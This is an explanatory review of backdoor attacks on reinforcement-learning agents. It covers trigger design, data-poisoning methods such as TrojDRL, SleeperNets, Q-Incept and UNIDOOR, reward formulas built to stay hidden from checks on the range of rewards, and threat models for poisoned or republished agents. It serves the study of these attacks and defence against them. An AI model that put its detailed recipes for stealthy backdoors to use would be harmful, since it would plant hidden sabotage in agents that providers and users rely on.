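# Backdoors in reinforcement-learning agents: injection, later activation, and the scratch-training and republished-model threat models

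## What is a backdoor in a reinforcement-learning agent?

A backdoor in a reinforcement-learning agent is a hidden link between a pattern the agent may observe and behaviour an attacker wants from it. Until the pattern appears, the agent does its ordinary job about as well as an agent without a backdoor. When it observes the pattern, it switches to the attacker's behaviour. Researchers borrowed the idea from work on image classifiers. In *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) describe an earlier demonstration in which a sticker on a stop sign made a backdoored network classify it as a speed limit sign. A backdoor can do more damage in an agent that flies or drives, because each action changes the situation in which the agent must choose the next one.

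### How such an agent learns

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. In Lunar Lander, a small simulated task that researchers have long used for testing, the agent controls a craft descending towards a landing pad. At each step the agent receives the *state*, eight numbers that give the craft's position, speed, tilt, rate of turn and whether each leg touches the ground. It picks one of four *actions*: do nothing, fire the main engine, or fire the left or the right orientation engine. The simulator then updates the craft's state and returns a *reward*, a number that is higher when the craft gets closer to a soft landing and lower when it crashes or burns fuel. A recorded step (state, action, reward) is called a *transition*.

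The *policy* is the function that maps what the agent observes to its next action. In deep reinforcement learning, it is a neural network, written $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$. For each state, the network typically outputs a probability for every available action.

A good policy has to look further than the next reward, since an engine burst that costs fuel now may save the landing later. The quantity to maximise is therefore the *return*, the sum of all rewards in an episode, with later ones marked down by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

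$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state if the agent keeps following its policy, $V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\sum_l \gamma^l r_{t+l}\mid s_t=s\big]$. The value is much higher when the craft is upright and slow above the pad than when it is tumbling near the ground.

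During training, the agent collects transitions, and the learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to better returns than expected more likely. These transitions are the algorithm's only source of information about what the designer intended. Anyone who can edit them can therefore change what the agent learns, as *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) showed in an early demonstration on Atari-playing agents.

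### Trigger, target action and the two stages

The *trigger* is the pattern in the agent's observations that switches the backdoor on, and the *target action* is the action the attacker wants the agent to take when the trigger is present. In the Lunar Lander experiments in *Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a trigger is a false reading in one of the eight numbers the agent observes. One design sets the tilt to 3.14 radians, as if the craft were upside down, and its target action is firing the main engine. Another sets the left leg's force sensor to 0, as if that leg had not touched down, and its target action is firing the right orientation engine.

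The attack has two stages. *Injection* puts the link between trigger and behaviour into the policy, usually by tampering with some part of training. *Activation* happens later, when the trigger appears to the deployed agent and the hidden behaviour follows. Injection changes the network's weights but not the code that runs it, so a reviewer who reads the code will find no suspicious "if" statement. To inject a backdoor, the attacker needs some control over the training process or the weights. To activate it, the attacker also needs a way to get a false reading or a marked object to the agent's sensors, without which the backdoor does nothing.

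Ma and colleagues report that their backdoored Lunar Lander agent averages 244.13 points per episode while the backdoor is inactive. When the backdoor is active, the agent fires its main engine repeatedly and averages -882.97, far worse than the -175.10 of a policy that chooses actions at random.

That last comparison depends on the task. In five of the six tasks for which the study gives such scores, the agent does worse than the random policy when the backdoor is active, sometimes only slightly. The exception is Pendulum, where the agent has to swing a rod upright and hold it there. Activating the backdoor lowers its score from -138.42 to -1379.11, slightly better than random play at -1410.43, so it loses roughly everything it gained from training. On Lunar Lander, the agent ends up well below random play, because a stuck main engine is especially harmful to a lander. The Lunar Lander score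 also assumes that the agent repeats the target action continuously, and a single false reading early in a descent might do very little harm.

### The attacker's two aims

The attacker wants the agent to obey the trigger and to behave normally otherwise. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *UNIDOOR*, write each aim as a separate formula. Let $F_s(s,\delta)$ be the state $s$ after the attacker has written the trigger $\delta$ into it, let $a^\dagger$ be the target action that belongs to that trigger, and let $\theta^\dagger$ be the weights of the backdoored policy. Where the agent chooses from a fixed menu of actions, obedience means making the target action as probable as possible whenever the trigger is there:

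$$\max_{\theta^\dagger}\ \mathbb{E}_{s,\delta}\big[\pi_{\theta^\dagger}(a^\dagger\mid F_s(s,\delta))\big]$$

When actions are continuous, like the torque on a robot's joint, the policy can't be expected to match the target action $a^\dagger$ exactly, so the attacker instead minimises the distance $\lVert\pi_{\theta^\dagger}(F_s(s,\delta))-a^\dagger\rVert$.

The disguise is a matter of staying close to the clean policy $\pi_\theta$ on every state that lacks the trigger:

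$$\min_{\theta^\dagger}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\ \text{without trigger}}\big[D\big(\pi_{\theta^\dagger}(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi_{\theta}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]$$

Here $D$ is a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical.

One set of weights has to serve both aims, and they can pull against each other. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanTO*, make the trade-off explicit. They attack agents that learn from a stock of recorded episodes rather than by live trial and error, and they add the two aims into a single sum. If one leaves out the history of earlier steps that these agents also take as input, it reads

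$$\min_{\tilde\pi}\ \sum_s \lVert\tilde\pi(s+\delta)-a^\dagger\rVert+\lambda\,\lVert\tilde\pi(s)-\pi(s)\rVert$$

with $\tilde\pi$ for the backdoored policy, $\pi$ for the original and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, for the weight the attacker gives to the disguise.

Both of these versions compare the policies state by state. In 2019, Kiourti and colleagues set a looser standard, which requires the backdoored agent's expected total reward in a clean environment to be within a small margin of the clean agent's. Two agents can meet that standard and still fly quite different approaches to the pad. The looser standard is the relevant one for a user who checks only the agent's score over a few trial episodes.

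### Measuring obedience and disguise

The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of trigger appearances at which the agent takes the target action:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{N_o}\sum_{i=1}^{N_o}\mathbf{1}\big[\pi_{\theta^\dagger}(F_s(s_i,\delta_i))=F_a(\delta_i)\big]$$

$N_o$ is the number of times the trigger appears, $F_a(\delta_i)$ is the target action for the $i$-th appearance, and the bracket equals 1 if the agent's action matches the target and 0 otherwise. Continuous actions match if they are within a set tolerance of the target.

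*Benign task performance* (BTP) is how well the backdoored agent does its ordinary task when no trigger is present, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{BTP}=\text{clip}\left(\frac{1}{N_e}\sum_{i=1}^{N_e}\frac{R_i-B_l}{B_u-B_l},\,0,\,1\right)$$

$R_i$ is the undiscounted total of rewards in episode $i$ of $N_e$ test episodes, $B_l$ is the average score of a random policy, and $B_u$ is the target score for the task. The clip cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. Suppose a backdoored lander averages 200 points, the random baseline is -175 and the target is 240. Then BTP is (200 + 175) / (240 + 175) = 375/415, or about 0.90. (These are round numbers for illustration.)

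Both measures are needed to judge a backdoor attack. An untouched agent has a perfect BTP but no working backdoor, while an agent that always fires its main engine would reach an ASR of 1 for that target action but never land. In *UNIDOOR*, Ma and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. For example, a BTP of 0.90 and an ASR of 0.30 give a harmonic mean of 0.45.

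Both numbers need some care when a reader carries them from one paper to another. Dai and colleagues divide the backdoored agent's score by the clean agent's score and use no random baseline. If the clean lander in the example scored 240, its backdoored copy would get 200/240, or 0.83, where the other formula gave 0.90. A plain ratio would also go wrong on tasks with negative scores. A Pendulum agent that fell from -138 to -276 would be twice as bad and come out at 2. (The clean agents in the *TrojanTO* experiments all have positive scores, so the problem does not arise there.)

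A policy that picks among Lunar Lander's four actions at random will hit the target a quarter of the time, so an ASR of 0.25 on that task may be due to chance. To account for this, Kiourti and colleagues counted how often a clean agent takes the target action. Chance hits are much less likely in continuous tasks. Dai and colleagues count a hit only if every component of the action falls within the tolerance, and their tasks range from 3 components for a hopping robot to 24 for a simulated hand that turns a pen. An ASR of 0.4 is therefore striking in these tasks, though it would be modest in one like Lunar Lander.

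### One action or a whole plan

Researchers call a backdoor *action-level* if, like the one described so far, it forces one chosen action each time the trigger appears. A *policy-level* backdoor switches the agent to a different long-run goal, such as losing the game or reaching another destination, and lets the agent choose the individual actions. In the driving example that both *UNIDOOR* and *TrojanTO* use, an action-level attacker makes the car turn sharply at a crowded junction, while a policy-level attacker makes it drive to a hospital instead of a school.

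Yang and colleagues built an early policy-level backdoor. Their agent crossed a grid full of holes and could observe only the squares next to it. It used a long short-term memory network, which carries information from one step to the next. Without the trigger, the agent walked to the user's destination in one corner. In the run they describe, a coloured patch appeared at the twelfth step only, and from then on the agent headed for the attacker's destination in the opposite corner. In effect, the network held two policies, one that maximised the user's reward and one that maximised the attacker's, and one appearance of the patch was enough to switch from the first to the second. They add that an attacker could train in a second trigger to switch the agent back, which would make the episode harder to reconstruct afterwards.

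That work dates from 2019 and used a toy environment. More recent attacks have mostly targeted single actions, and Ma and colleagues explain why in *UNIDOOR*. A policy-level attacker has to retrain the agent to change the goal, whereas an action-level attacker only has to show the trigger at different moments. Ma and colleagues also argue that policy-level backdoors depend on a network with memory. This seems right for a trigger that appears once and disappears, but less so for one that stays in view, since a network without memory can keep responding to a trigger it can still observe.

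In practice, action-level and policy-level backdoors overlap. The lander that fires its main engine until it crashes has an action-level backdoor, but theеffect is what a policy-level attacker would want. Similarly, when Dai and colleagues kept the trigger in place for ten steps in their own action-level attack, the agent's normalised score dropped from 0.866 to 0.018.

### Attacks that resemble a backdoor

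An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to make a network get it wrong. Yang and colleagues point out that research on this attack assumes nobody has manipulated the network, so the attacker only finds a weakness that was already there. An *adversarial policy* also leaves the victim network unchanged. The attacker controls another participant in the environment, typically an opponent in a game, and trains it to create situations that the victim handles badly. Ma and colleagues note in *UNIDOOR* that superhuman Go programs have lost to such opponents.

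In *poisoning*, an attacker alters training data or rewards to push the agent away from its designer's goal. Ordinary poisoning changes the agent's behavior in general, so a decent test of the finished agent may reveal it. Attackers often use poisoning to inject a backdoor, but they confine the poisoning's effect to states that contain the trigger.

For telling a backdoor from a weakness that any agent would have, Kiourti and colleagues offer a usable test. They require that a *clean* policy perform about equally well with and without the trigger:

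$$\big|R(\pi^*,\mathcal{E})-R(\pi^*,\tilde{\mathcal{E}})\big|<\epsilon$$

where $\pi^*$ is the clean policy, $\mathcal{E}$ the normal environment, $\tilde{\mathcal{E}}$ the same environment with the trigger in it, and $R$ the expected total reward. Lunar Lander shows why one would want this control. A healthy agent that receives a false report of being upside down may well do something foolish too, and then the crash says little about a backdoor. In two multi-agent tasks that Ma and colleagues added to *Angel or Demon*, conventionally trained agents had an ASR of 0.000, against roughly 0.5 to 0.67 for agents that took in the backdoor while learning from scratch without any further changes to their training. A gap of that size is hard to put down to ordinary fragility.

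### Who acts, when, and with what access

The *provider* is the party that trains an agent and then deploys it or uploads it to a platform. Ma and colleagues describe two scenarios in *Angel or Demon*, which differ in when an attacker intervenes.

In the *scratch-training scenario* (TM-Scratch), the attacker injects the backdoor while the provider is training the agent from scratch. The provider is honest, but the agent it releases already contains the backdoor. The attacker doesn't have to run the training, but must influence both the states and the rewards used in it, either by disturbing the environment or by editing stored transitions.

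In the *republished-model scenario* (TM-Post), the provider's agent is finished and clean when it appears on the platform. An attacker downloads it, trains it further to inject the backdoor, and publishes the altered copy. The attacker controls all of the extra training, which runs on his own machines, and can influence the structure of the network. In the matching case in *UNIDOOR*, he does not know the algorithm or settings used to train the original agent.

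Dai and colleagues sort attacks by stage alone. *Pre-training* attacks poison a dataset before anyone trains on it. *During-training* attacks interfere with the training loop, for instance by changing reward signals, and *post-training* attacks modify a finished model. The two schemes agree on the plain cases and come apart on several others:

| Case | Who injects | Stage | Which scenario? |
|---|---|---|---|
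| Interference with a provider's training run | An outsider, or someone inside with limited reach | During training | Scratch-training |
| Download, alteration, new upload | A third party | Post-training | Republished-model |
| Poisoned dataset | Whoever supplies or edits the data | Pre-training | Neither exactly; nearer to scratch-training |
| Company insider who alters finished weights | An employee | Post-training | Neither; nothing is downloaded or republished |
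| Second backdoor on top of a first | One attacker, twice | During and post-training | Both |
| Dishonest provider | The provider | Any | Neither |

(Oubo Ma of Zhejiang University is an author of *UNIDOOR*, *TrojanTO* and *Angel or Demon*, so the vocabulary these papers share is no sign of independent agreement.)

A poisoned dataset matters most for agents that learn from recorded episodes. The attacker may have finished tampering with the data long before training starts, so the provider could watch the entire run without catching anyone. As in the scratch-training scenario, an honest provider unknowingly trains the backdoor into the agent.

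A backdoor is harder to defend against when the provider is dishonest. The main text of *Angel or Demon* treats provider and attacker as separate parties, but its appendix counts "adversarial modification by the original provider" among the realistic forms of the republished-model scenario. The technique is the same whether the provider or a stranger continues training the finished agent to add a backdoor, but the defender's options differ. When a stranger republishes an altered agent, a clean original exists, and a user or platform can in principle compare the copy with it. A dishonest provider may never have released a clean version. He may also have put the backdoor in from the start of training, since *UNIDOOR* lists the provider as a possible attacker with full control over training and complete knowledge of the agent. The user then has no honest party upstream, and verifying that the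 file comes from the provider does not show that it is free of backdoors.

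## How does tampering with training data create a backdoor?

An attacker who edits some of the transitions an agent learns from can train it to respond to the trigger as a second task alongside its ordinary one. The attacker only has to write the trigger into the recorded state and replace the reward with one that depends on the action. Finding a reward that works in every task is much harder, and much of the progress between 2019 and 2025 came from better ways of choosing it.

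### One altered transition

Kiourti and colleagues tested TrojDRL in 2019 on six games, including Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bat a ball against a wall of bricks. Their trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the top left corner of the screen. Suppose the target action is moving right. The attacker stamps the patch on a state before the agent observes it, lets the agent choose its action, and then overwrites the reward with +1 if the agent moved right and -1 otherwise. The stamped state, the action and the false reward then enter the training data like any other transition.

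The training algorithm in these experiments is an *actor-critic* method, which trains two networks side by side. One is the policy, and the other estimates the value $V(s)$ of each state. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. The *advantage* of the action is how much better it is than the policy's average choice in that state:

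$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

For each transition, the algorithm moves the policy's weights a small step of size $\eta$:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The gradient points in the direction that makes action $a$ more probable in state $s$, so a positive advantage raises that probability and a negative one lowers it.

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent moves right when the patch is on the screen. Ignoring later rewards, the average reward in a state with the patch is $p-(1-p)=2p-1$. Moving right therefore has an advantage of $1-(2p-1)=2(1-p)$, and every other action has an advantage of $-2p$. An untrained agent that picks among Breakout's four actions at random has $p=0.25$, which gives +1.5 for moving right and -0.5 for the rest. Each update on an altered transition raises $p$. As $p$ approaches 1, the advantage of moving right shrinks to zero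 and the updates stop raising $p$, but by then the agent's weights already link the patch to moving right.

The penalty of -1 is necessary. If the attacker gave +1 for every action in a stamped state, the value network would learn to assign a value of 1 to all such states, and no action would have an advantage over the others. Kiourti and colleagues used such a reward only in an untargeted version of the attack, meant to make the agent act at random once the trigger appeared.

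The network processes stamped and clean states with the same weights, so early in training, learning to move right in stamped states probably also makes it move right more often in clean ones. But clean transitions vastly outnumber altered ones, and they lower the probability of moving right wherever that loses the ball. Only the patch reliably separates the two kinds of data, so the network can fit both by making its output depend on the patch.

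Kiourti and colleagues considered two levels of access. Their *strong* attacker, for instance a dishonest company that trains agents for clients, can change states, actions and rewards. He forces the target action in half of the stamped states and some other action in the other half, so that the data always contain both rewards. Their *weak* attacker tampers only with the environment, so he can change states and rewards but has to wait for the agent to try the target action on its own. Neither attacker can change the network's architecture or the learning algorithm.

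The extra access made little difference on Atari. For attacks with a single target action, it was enough to alter 20,000 of 80 million training states, a poisoning rate of 0.025%, and the agents then took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the trigger was present. In Breakout, the researchers also kept the patch on screen from a random moment onwards and counted the states until the agent lost a life. The average was 24 under the strong attack and 26 under the weak one, compared with 723 for a clean agent. Without the patch, the two backdoored agents lasted 660 and 621 states and the clean agent 613. (The standard deviations there run from 364 to 472, so those last three numbers are practically the same.)

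The 2019 method was tested on Atari games, which made it look more broadly effective than it is. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) found that Breakout and Q\*bert, both Atari games, were highly susceptible to poisoning, but that the same kind of fixed reward did much worse on driving and robot tasks.

### Where fixed rewards go wrong

The calculation above left out later rewards, but an agent maximises its whole return. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and that, in some stamped state, the target action leads to a state worth 10 while another action leads to a state worth 20. With fixed rewards of +1 and -1, the returns are

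$$\text{target: } 1+0.9\times10=10\qquad\text{other: } -1+0.9\times20=17$$

The agent gives up 2 points now to gain 9 later, and the target action loses.

The attacker could pay more. If he replaces +1 and -1 with $+c$ and $-c$, any $c$ above 4.5 would be enough here, because $c+9$ has to exceed $-c+18$. But the necessary $c$ depends on how much the target action costs the agent in each state, and an attacker who fixes $c$ in advance does not know that. Rathbun and colleagues prove that no fixed reward works everywhere. For whatever $c$ the attacker has chosen, they construct a small decision problem that defeats it. In a stamped starting state, the target action earns $c$ and nothing more. The other action earns $-c$ but leads to a state called "Survive", where the agent collects $c$ at every step from then on. The other action wins if

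$$\frac{c}{1-\gamma}-c>c$$

The constant $c$ drops out, and what remains is $\gamma>\tfrac12$. (Their sum leaves the first reward in "Survive" undiscounted. With the usual discounting the threshold is 2/3, still far below the 0.99 or so that is common in practice.)

Their other counterexample concerns the disguise. An agent can reach a finish line, where a reward of $c$ awaits, by a fast path or by a slow path with one extra stop. A clean agent takes the fast path, since discounting makes a later prize worth less. During poisoned training, however, each stop carries the trigger with probability $\beta$, the poisoning rate, and an agent that has learned the backdoor collects a bonus of $c$ there. The two returns are

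$$\text{slow: }\gamma\beta c+\gamma^2\beta c+\gamma^3c\qquad\text{fast: }\gamma\beta c+\gamma^2c$$

and the slow path wins whenever $\gamma>1-\beta$. The agent has then learned to dawdle, and it keeps dawdling after deployment, when nobody pays it to.

When the prize at the finish is as large as the attacker's bonus $c$, as in the example, a poisoning rate of 0.5% causes this only if the discount factor exceeds 0.995. If the prize is only a fortieth of $c$ and the discount factor is 0.99, a poisoning rate of about 0.025% is enough. An attacker who raises $c$ to make the agent obey therefore risks exposing the attack.

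When Rathbun and colleagues raised the fixed reward from 5 to 10 in Car Racing, a simulated driving task, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 18.1% to 73.0%, but the agent's ordinary return fell from 96.2% of a clean agent's to 26.6%. These are averages over three training runs that varied widely, but the direction matches the theory's prediction. Ma and colleagues found the same problem in *UNIDOOR*, where no single fixed reward in the range they tried worked for all 38 combinations of trigger, target action and task.

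### A reward that cancels what comes next

If the value of the next state is what spoils the attack, the attacker can subtract it. In the SleeperNets reward for a step whose state $\tilde s$ carries the trigger, $a^\dagger$ is the target action and $V$ is the value of the agent's current policy in the poisoned task:

$$R'(\tilde s,a,s')=\mathbf 1[a=a^\dagger]-\gamma V(s')$$

The agent goes on to collect a discounted value of $\gamma V(s')$ from the next state. The two terms cancel, and only the 1 or the 0 is left. In the example above:

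$$\text{target: }(1-9)+9=1\qquad\text{other: }(0-18)+18=0$$

The target action now wins by 1, however much the later states are worth.

On its own, this change would ruin the disguise. A stamped state is now worth at most 1, while the same state without the trigger might be worth 18, and the agent would learn to shun actions that lead to valuable states because the trigger sometimes wipes out their value. The attacker therefore also corrects the reward of the step before. When a clean state $s$ leads to a stamped state $\tilde s'$ whose clean version is $s'$, the recorded reward becomes

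$$R'(s,a,\tilde s')=R(s,a,s')-\gamma V(\tilde s')+\gamma V(s')$$

This removes the value of the stamped state and puts back the value of the clean one.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that these rewards achieve both of the attacker's aims. To prove success, they substitute the reward into the definition of value, which simplifies to $V(\tilde s)=\pi(a^\dagger\mid\tilde s)$. The value of a stamped state is therefore the probability that the agent takes the target action there. Its maximum is 1, which a policy reaches only by always taking the target action when the trigger is present.

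For stealth, they show that every policy has the same value in the clean states of the poisoned task as in the original task. Let $D$ list the difference between the two values in each state, and let $P$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another. The substitution yields $D=\gamma PD$. Multiplying by $P$ averages the entries of $D$, so it cannot increase the largest absolute difference, and multiplying by $\gamma<1$ shrinks any nonzero difference. Every difference must therefore be zero, so a policy is optimal in the clean states of the poisoned task exactly when it is optimal in the original.

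These guarantees hold "in the limit", meaning for a learner that reaches an optimal policy, which real training does not. The proofs also require that stamped states never occur in the clean task, because genuine rewards would otherwise contradict the false ones, and that each stamped state correspond to exactly one clean state. The attacker must know the value of the current policy in every state and be able to write rewards of any size. In practice, Rathbun and colleagues say, it is enough for stamped states to be rare in ordinary training.

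To estimate the values, the attacker has to wait. Earlier attackers, including TrojDRL's, worked in the *inner loop* of training, where the agent interacts with the environment. They had to decide whether and how to alter a step as it happened, before its consequences were known. The *outer-loop* attacker in SleeperNets lets the agent finish the episode and edits the record before the algorithm learns from it. By then he can estimate the value of any step from the rewards that followed it:

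$$\hat V(s_t)=\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}r_i$$

The estimate is noisy but correct on average. Both attackers need the same access to the machine that runs the training. The outer-loop attacker has a further advantage because the agent acts on clean observations throughout each episode, so the trigger does not directly affect the scores a provider monitors during training.

Rathbun and colleagues tested the attack on agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm. In this practical version, they replaced the 1 and 0 with $+c$ and $-c$ and scaled the cancelling term up or down. They compared it with TrojDRL's weak attacker, whose fixed rewards they also tuned to each task. Returns are percentages of a clean agent's return, capped at 100%.

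| Task | Poisoning rate | SleeperNets: ASR | SleeperNets: return | Fixed rewards: ASR | Fixed rewards: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.03% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| Q\*bert | 0.03% | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 100% | 100% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 0.5% | 100% | 96.5% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Car Racing | 0.5% | 100% | 97.0% | 73.0% | 26.6% |
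| Highway Merge (driving) | 0.5% | 100% | 99.0% | 57.2% | 91.4% |

(BadRL, a 2023 attack that targets the states where the target action does most harm, had a lower ASR than TrojDRL on all six tasks in the form they tested.)

The poisoning rates in the table are upper limits. The attackers stopped altering data whenever the attack success rate (ASR) was at 100%, so the share of data they actually poisoned fell to 0.001% in Breakout and 0.0006% in Bitcoin trading.

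The uniform 100% is the best result from several settings per task, six for SleeperNets on most tasks but only two for the fixed rewards. With less suitable settings, SleeperNets also had an ASR below 30% on Car Racing. One of those failures shows the effect of the cancelling term, because with $c=10$ the ASR was 22.3% without the term and 100% with it applied in full. On Highway Merge, a larger $c$ was enough without any cancelling. SleeperNets came close to 100% there with $c=20$, while the inner-loop attacker reached only 57% with $c=40$ at the same poisoning rate, so the improvement must have come from editing finished episodes.

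The worked example also helps explain the order of the tasks, since the attacker must offer a larger reward when the target action does more harm. In Bitcoin trading, the target action is a bet against the currency, which the agent can reverse the next day. On Highway Merge, it is a merge to the right that may end in a collision.

### Keeping false rewards within the normal range

To cancel the value of future rewards, the attacker has to include that value in the recorded reward, which can make the false rewards large. In the worked example, they are $1-9=-8$ for the target action and $0-18=-18$ for the other. If the clean version of the state is worth 18, the step before it receives an extra $0.9\times(18-1)=15.3$ once the agent has learned the backdoor. In a game whose genuine rewards all lie between -1 and 1, anyone who plotted the rewards would notice these values. With a discount factor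 of 0.99, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to a value of 100, so the false rewards can be larger still. Rathbun and colleagues named the size of these rewards as the main limitation of SleeperNets in 2024.

Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, measured the false rewards that the older attacks insert in Q\*bert, where genuine rewards lie between 0 and 1. The false ones ranged from -5 to +6, so a check that flags every reward outside the natural range would catch them with no false alarms. Many training programs also routinely clip rewards to a fixed range, which defeats the attack even if no one suspects it. Clipping rewards in the worked example to between -1 and 1 turns both false rewards into -1. The returns are then $-1+9=8$ for the target action and $-1+18=17$ for the other, so the target action again has the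 lower return.

On Highway Merge, SleeperNets had an attack success rate of 100% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% when there was no limit on the rewards it could insert. When Rathbun and colleagues restricted those rewards to the range of genuine rewards, the attack success rate was only 1.5%, even at a poisoning rate of 10%.

Their new attack, Q-Incept, works within the range by changing which action gets the credit for a good outcome. The attacker looks through a finished episode for a step at which the agent did something that turned out well. He stamps the trigger on the state, replaces the recorded action with the target action, and sets the reward to the top of the natural range. The states that followed stay as they were, so the record now shows the target action leading to a result it never produced. At steps where some other action turned out badly, he stamps the trigger, keeps the action,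 and sets the reward to the bottom of the range. In the worked example, the target action now gets the credit for the state worth 20:

$$\text{target: }1+0.9\times20=19\qquad\text{other: }-1+0.9\times20=17$$

The target action wins by 2, and no reward has left the range from -1 to 1.

Forcing the agent to take the target action, as TrojDRL's strong attacker does, does not have this effect, because the agent really performs the action and the data record its real consequences. Rathbun and colleagues give a decision problem in which the target action ends the episode with no reward and the alternative gives a reward of 1 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the alternative is worth 99. An attacker who can give a reward of at most 1 cannot make the target action the better choice, however often they force it. With relabelling, the target action appears to be worth 100.

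The guarantees resemble those of SleeperNets. In the idealised poisoned task, the target action is optimal in every stamped state, and a policy is optimal in the clean states exactly when it is optimal in the original task. The stealth result is somewhat weaker because only optimal policies are sure to keep their true value in clean states. Relabelling can inflate the value of a mediocre policy, whereas SleeperNets preserves the value of every policy there. The proofs again assume that stamped states never occur naturally and match clean states one to one, and that the learner reaches the optimum. They also assume a fixed set of actions and an attacker who knows the best action in every state. The proof of success omits the clipping that keeps the rewards in range. With clipping, the target action is still at least as good as every alternative, but another action may tie with it.

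A real attacker does not know the best action, so Q-Incept trains a value network on the agent's clean experience and favours steps that this network rates as unusually good or bad. The extra network slows training. On the researchers' desktop, Q\*bert ran at 730 simulation steps per second under Q-Incept, compared with about 1,000 under the older attacks. In most of the tasks where the researchers counted, the attack relabelled the action in about half of the steps it poisoned. Each relabelled step records an action the agent never took, so a provider that kept a separate, protected log of the actions sent to the environment could in principle find the mismatches.

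The table below gives results on seven tasks. Each figure is an average over five training runs, and all three attacks keep rewards within the range of genuine ones. CAGE-2 is a simulation in which the agent defends a computer network. The number of altered states is the poisoning rate times the length of training, so it is an upper limit.

| Task | Poisoning rate | Altered states, at most | Q-Incept: ASR | SleeperNets: ASR | TrojDRL: ASR |
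|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 15,000 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 3,000 | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 45,000 | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 120,000 | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 30,000 | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| CAGE-2 | 1% | 50,000 | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 10,000 | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

A higher poisoning rate doesn't always mean more altered states. The attacker alters fewer states in Highway Merge at 10% than in Frogger at 0.3%, because training on Highway Merge lasts only 100,000 steps. Attack success can fall steeply as the rate drops. On Q\*bert, Q-Incept had an ASR of 98.3% at a poisoning rate of 0.03% but only 21.1% at 0.01%. On CAGE-2, halving the rate to 0.5% cut the ASR from 93.2% to 30.6%.

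Two further experiments support the explanation of why Q-Incept works. When the researchers switched off only the relabelling on CAGE-2, the ASR stayed below 5%. On Highway Merge, the ASR rose from 61.6% to 93.4% when they gave the attacker a value network fully trained in advance. Without it, the attacker evidently had too little time to learn which actions were good.

Rathbun and colleagues describe the Q-Incept agents' ordinary scores as better than or comparable to those under the older attacks. That is true for most of the tasks but overstates the result on Pacman, where, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, Q-Incept agents averaged 457 points and SleeperNets agents averaged 585. Scores vary widely between runs, but a provider who knew what score to expect might question the lower average.

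### Searching for a reward during training

In *UNIDOOR*, also from 2025, Ma and colleagues kept the simple scheme of $+r$ for the target action and $-r$ for every other action, but let the attacker adjust $r$ during training. In their 38 trials with fixed rewards, a larger $r$ tended to make the backdoor more reliable and the agent worse at its ordinary task. If that holds generally, most tasks should have a middle value that works for both, and the attacker can look for it by watching how the agent performs.

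The attacker keeps two running averages, one of the agent's ordinary performance and one of how often it obeys the trigger. He alters nothing at first, because linking one pattern to one action is much easier to learn than landing a spacecraft, and the easy task would dominate training before the agent had made any progress on the hard one. Once the agent is improving, he starts poisoning and raises $r$ for as long as obedience lags behind. When obedience has settled, he narrows the range for $r$. If ordinary performance falls, the current $r$ becomes the new upper limit, and if obedience falls, it becomes the new lower limit. The next $r$ is the midpoint of the range. He changes $r$ sparingly because each change disrupts the learning of both tasks.

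Continuous actions require one more step. An agent that sets the torque on several joints will almost never hit the target action by chance, so the attacker would have nothing to reward. UNIDOOR therefore writes the target action into some of the altered transitions and leaves others as they are, so that the agent gets examples of both kinds. Q-Incept makes the same edit for a different reason: it chooses steps with good outcomes, whereas UNIDOOR rewrites actions at a fixed frequency, whatever the outcome. (In both papers by Rathbun and colleagues, the tasks with continuous controls were cut down to a menu of discrete actions.)

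Ma and colleagues tested UNIDOOR on 11 tasks with 53 backdoor designs and three training algorithms. For agents with a single backdoor, UNIDOOR averaged a BTP of 0.939 and an ASR of 0.850. TrojDRL, which uses fixed rewards of +1 and -1, averaged 0.908 and 0.576. The same fixed rewards don't suit every task. On Lunar Lander, they were too weak, with an ASR of 0.410 compared with UNIDOOR's 0.913. On Half Cheetah, a running robot task, they were too strong. The ASR was 0.952, but BTP fell to 0.658, while UNIDOOR kept BTP at 0.844 with a slightly higher ASR.

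The adaptive search accounts for most of this. When Ma and colleagues removed it, the harmonic mean of BTP and ASR fell from 0.895 to 0.508 on the classic control tasks and from 0.872 to 0.020 on the simulated robots. Removing action rewriting barely changed the mean on the control tasks, several of which have discrete actions, but lowered it to 0.450 on the robots.

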